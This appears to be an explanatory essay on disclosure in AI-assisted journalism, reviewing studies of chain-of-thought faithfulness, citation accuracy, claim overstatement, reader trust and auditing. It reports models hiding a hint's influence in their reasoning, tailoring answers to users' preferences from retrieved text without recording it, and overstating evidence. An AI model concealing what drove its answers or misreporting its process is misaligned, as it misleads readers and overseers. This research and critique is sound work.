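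Researchers can't easily observe what happens inside a model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that they usually look for inconsistencies in its behaviour instead. In a common test, they record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. A model that switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them scores 25%. Some switches happen by chance, so researchers may adjust the score for them.

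*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. The accounts that left out the hint's influence tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

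The exact scores are less certain than the general problem. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication by an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, could not reproduce the DeepSeek result. The replication used a language model to judge whether each account mentioned and used the hint. A newer judge model rated the same DeepSeek-R1 accounts as much more faithful than an older one did.

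Young tested 12 models that anyone can download and found scores from about 40% to 90%. He also ran a keyword search on the models' intermediate reasoning and their answers, and found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. A publisher that showed only the explanation in the answer would therefore leave out many influences that appear in the reasoning.

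The Redwood replication covered thirty models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had stated that its newer models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to work. The replication found that they still did, though less often than older models. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at least as often as the Claude models did, but rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a mention of the hint that was in the full version. Either way, a publisher can't show readers reasoning that the developer doesn't release.

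More reassuringly, all thirty models mentioned a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median difference of about 21 percentage points. Wrong hints are the most likely to put errors into a story.

In a newsroom, the influence may come from a document the model retrieves rather than from the editor's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on subjects such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also saw text suggesting the user's preferences, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool had supposedly retrieved, such as emails. When an answer matched the user's preference, every model was less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the text was in the retrieved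 material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference.

Some of those answers might have taken the same side even without any sign of the user's views. Models may also give less attention to retrieved text, which would leave less influence to record. Still, an agent that reads an editor's emails before drafting a story could slant the story without leaving any trace in its reasoning.

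For calculations, a publisher can replace the model's account with the steps that produced the result. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. If a newspaper calculates a budget percentage this way and publishes the code, the code is a faithful explanation because running it produced the number. The code might still divide by the wrong year's budget, but anyone who reruns it can find the mistake. The method can't explain choices such as which fact to put first, because no formula produces them.

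### A working link and a supporting source

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because a real source does not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Readers can tell that something is wrong when a link is dead, but when it leads to a relevant page, they have to read the page to discover that it does not support the claim.

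AI search tools often cited dead links in early 2025. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review that March, the Tow Center gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In its 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. The researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

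The Tow Center measured how well the tools could find an article, not how accurately they reported its contents. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web searches and checked the citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

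Citations became less accurate as the models searched more. With a limit of two searches or other tool calls, the cited page supported GPT-5.4's claim 79% of the time, compared with 17% when the limit was 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. This suggests that a model drafting from three council documents should cite more accurately than one that searches the whole web. Even with the lowest limit, though, about one in five citations did not support the claim.

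The method may overstate the problem. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. A language model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes an earlier test in which cited pages supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. There is no single current error rate, but even at 94%, about one citation in 17 would lack support.

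A source can also support only part of a claim. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems for "smoothing", or drawing conclusions stronger or broader than the evidence allows. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for exceptions and contrary evidence. A language model then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence.

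On the largest of the four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe overstatement was less common, at 2% for Sol, 4% for Opus and 35% for Gemini. An agent told to look for contrary evidence will often find some, so an ordinary editor would probably object to fewer of these conclusions. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

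A link to a single passage can hide the limits of a finding. Suppose an article reports that a new bus route reduced traffic and links to a sentence in a study that says so. If the next page of the study limits the finding to weekday mornings, a reader who sees only the linked sentence will think the claim is sound. The link should therefore open the passage within the full document.

The displayed source may also not be the one behind the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that pages the chatbots retrieved but did not cite supported a substantial share of claims. Other claims had no support in any retrieved page and tended to be less accurate. Sourcing was the most common problem in the BBC and EBU study, so better citations would address much of what its journalists objected to.

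Newsrooms can automate some of the checking, but paraphrases are much harder for software to match than exact quotations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model configurations on whether legal citations fitted the text around them. All identified at least 93% of the easy cases but only 52% to 83% of the hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-positive rate, at about 5%, but identified only 54% of the hard cases. A newsroom could use such a model to decide which links an editor should read first, but if a claim could harm someone, a person still needs to read the link even when it passes.

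### Persuasion without checking

People may trust an answer more simply because it has citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked questions on a website and received answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from earlier queries. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, either because of what they found or because doubt had led them to check.

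In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of an AI answer. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and some with links to three sources. The last column of the table shows the share of all questions that participants got right.

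| What people saw | Agreed with a correct AI answer | Agreed with a wrong AI answer | Got the question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When people saw both an explanation and sources, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

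Explanations still raised the share of questions people got right, because they increased agreement with correct answers more than with wrong ones. At these rates, they would do this unless about 70% or more of the AI's answers were wrong. But a newspaper can't weigh all its claims equally, because it does more harm for readers to believe a false accusation than to doubt a correct sports score.

The sources in this experiment were unusually good. The researchers found them relevant and generally accurate, so a participant who opened one could often find the right answer. A source that only appeared to support a false claim would have helped less. Although the questions were hard and participants were paid to take part, they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Newspaper readers with less reason to check would probably open sources less often.

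People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI system's verdict about a claim or to do more research. They could open the evidence on the same page with a click. They rated the evidence as the most useful information they had, but used it less when they also had a written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

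People often miss flaws in displayed reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people faulty chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. Those who failed to spot an error still reported high trust. A reader who already believes the council wastes money may therefore accept weak reasoning behind a story about council waste.

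The most favourable result for showing the work comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026). In one of its experiments, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten statements about an online shop's visitors from -3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. For example, one put visits from the United States at over 2,000 times those from Colombia, when the true ratio was 1,844. One group saw only the statements, another saw the computer code and its output, and a third saw the steps of the analysis beside each statement.

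| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps of the analysis | 2.79 | -2.17 |

The steps seem to have worked very well, but the display marked every wrong statement and the conflicting part of the analysis in red, so people knew where the errors were. A newsroom whose software could mark errors this way would correct the article before publishing it.

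The result for code is more relevant to a newspaper, because nothing in the code marked the errors. Seeing the code still raised belief in correct statements and lowered belief in wrong ones, though on average people remained undecided about the wrong ones. About half the people who saw code were beginners or had no coding experience. This is good evidence that a display can help people tell true statements from false ones, at least when they have a reason to examine it and can see the relevant numbers on the same screen. It fits earlier research, described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which concluded that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

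The people who saw the errors in red also rated the chatbot as less reliable overall than those who saw code. That was reasonable, since 40% of its statements were wrong. But if showing errors lowers trust, publishers have a reason to choose displays that look thorough but reveal little.

### What openness costs

Linking every claim to its evidence can expose the people who supplied it. Suppose a council employee leaks a memo that only six people received. Blacking out her name won't protect her if each copy had slightly different wording, or if the council can see who opened the file. Publishing the software's log is riskier still, because it may contain the entire memo and the reporter's instructions. Instead, the newspaper can have a second editor check the sentence based on the memo against the original, and still link the article's other claims to their evidence.

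Public documents may also contain private information. The transcript of a meeting might include a resident's address or an account of her illness, and a link from a popular article would expose it to many more people than the council's website does. The newspaper can show only the relevant lines, although this makes it harder for readers to see what was left out. For a statistic, it can publish the totals and the formula instead of individual records. Even totals can identify people when the numbers are small, as in a table showing that one pupil at a village school was suspended.

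Evidence on the web can change or disappear after publication. A newspaper can keep a dated copy of each page it links to, but it then has to pay for storage and may need permission to show the copy to readers.

Most readers will never open the evidence or a long note, so a publisher should put important limits in the article itself. If the Eastmere budget does not give a purpose for the extra tax money, readers should learn this from the sentence about taxes, not from a supporting document.

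A publisher can also appear more open than it is. It might release full records only for its best articles, or ask a model to write a convincing account of checks that nobody made. Readers who see only what is published cannot tell. An independent auditor could detect this if the outlet kept a complete record of every automated article and let the auditor choose which to examine. If a tenth of the records were false, a random sample of 30 would include at least one false record about 96% of the time, although the auditor would still have to recognise it.

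The outlet could rewrite its records before the auditor arrived. To make such changes detectable, it could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of publication, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed the record afterwards. The fingerprint can't show that the record was true, so the auditor would also have to compare the record with the original documents and ask the named editors what they did.

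An auditor can examine confidential material that the outlet can't publish, if the outlet's agreement with its source allows it. The main drawback is the cost. At two hours per article, a sample of 30 would take 60 hours, which a newsroom with one employee could hardly afford. Several small outlets could share an auditor, or submit only their riskiest articles.

### What an outsider can check

Of the six levels of disclosure, an outsider can use source lists and claim-level links without trusting the model's account of itself, as long as the documents are available. A reader can check whether page 31 of the Eastmere budget supports the figure in the sentence about roads, even if the model didn't use that page to write it. Published code and data don't require that trust either, because anyone with the skill can rerun the analysis.

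Unless an auditor has examined it, readers have to take the publisher's word for a log, as they do for an AI label or a process note. But if the newsroom's software automatically records each document, draft and edit, the log can be better evidence than an explanation from the model, which is only more text generated when the publisher asks it afterwards what it did.

Recorded reasoning is the only level that consists of the model's account of itself. Readers can check any calculation or quotation in it against the source documents, but a link to those documents would be enough for that. They can't check a statement that the model ignored the editor's suggestion or gave both sides equal weight. A publisher should therefore not present recorded reasoning as proof of how the model produced an article.
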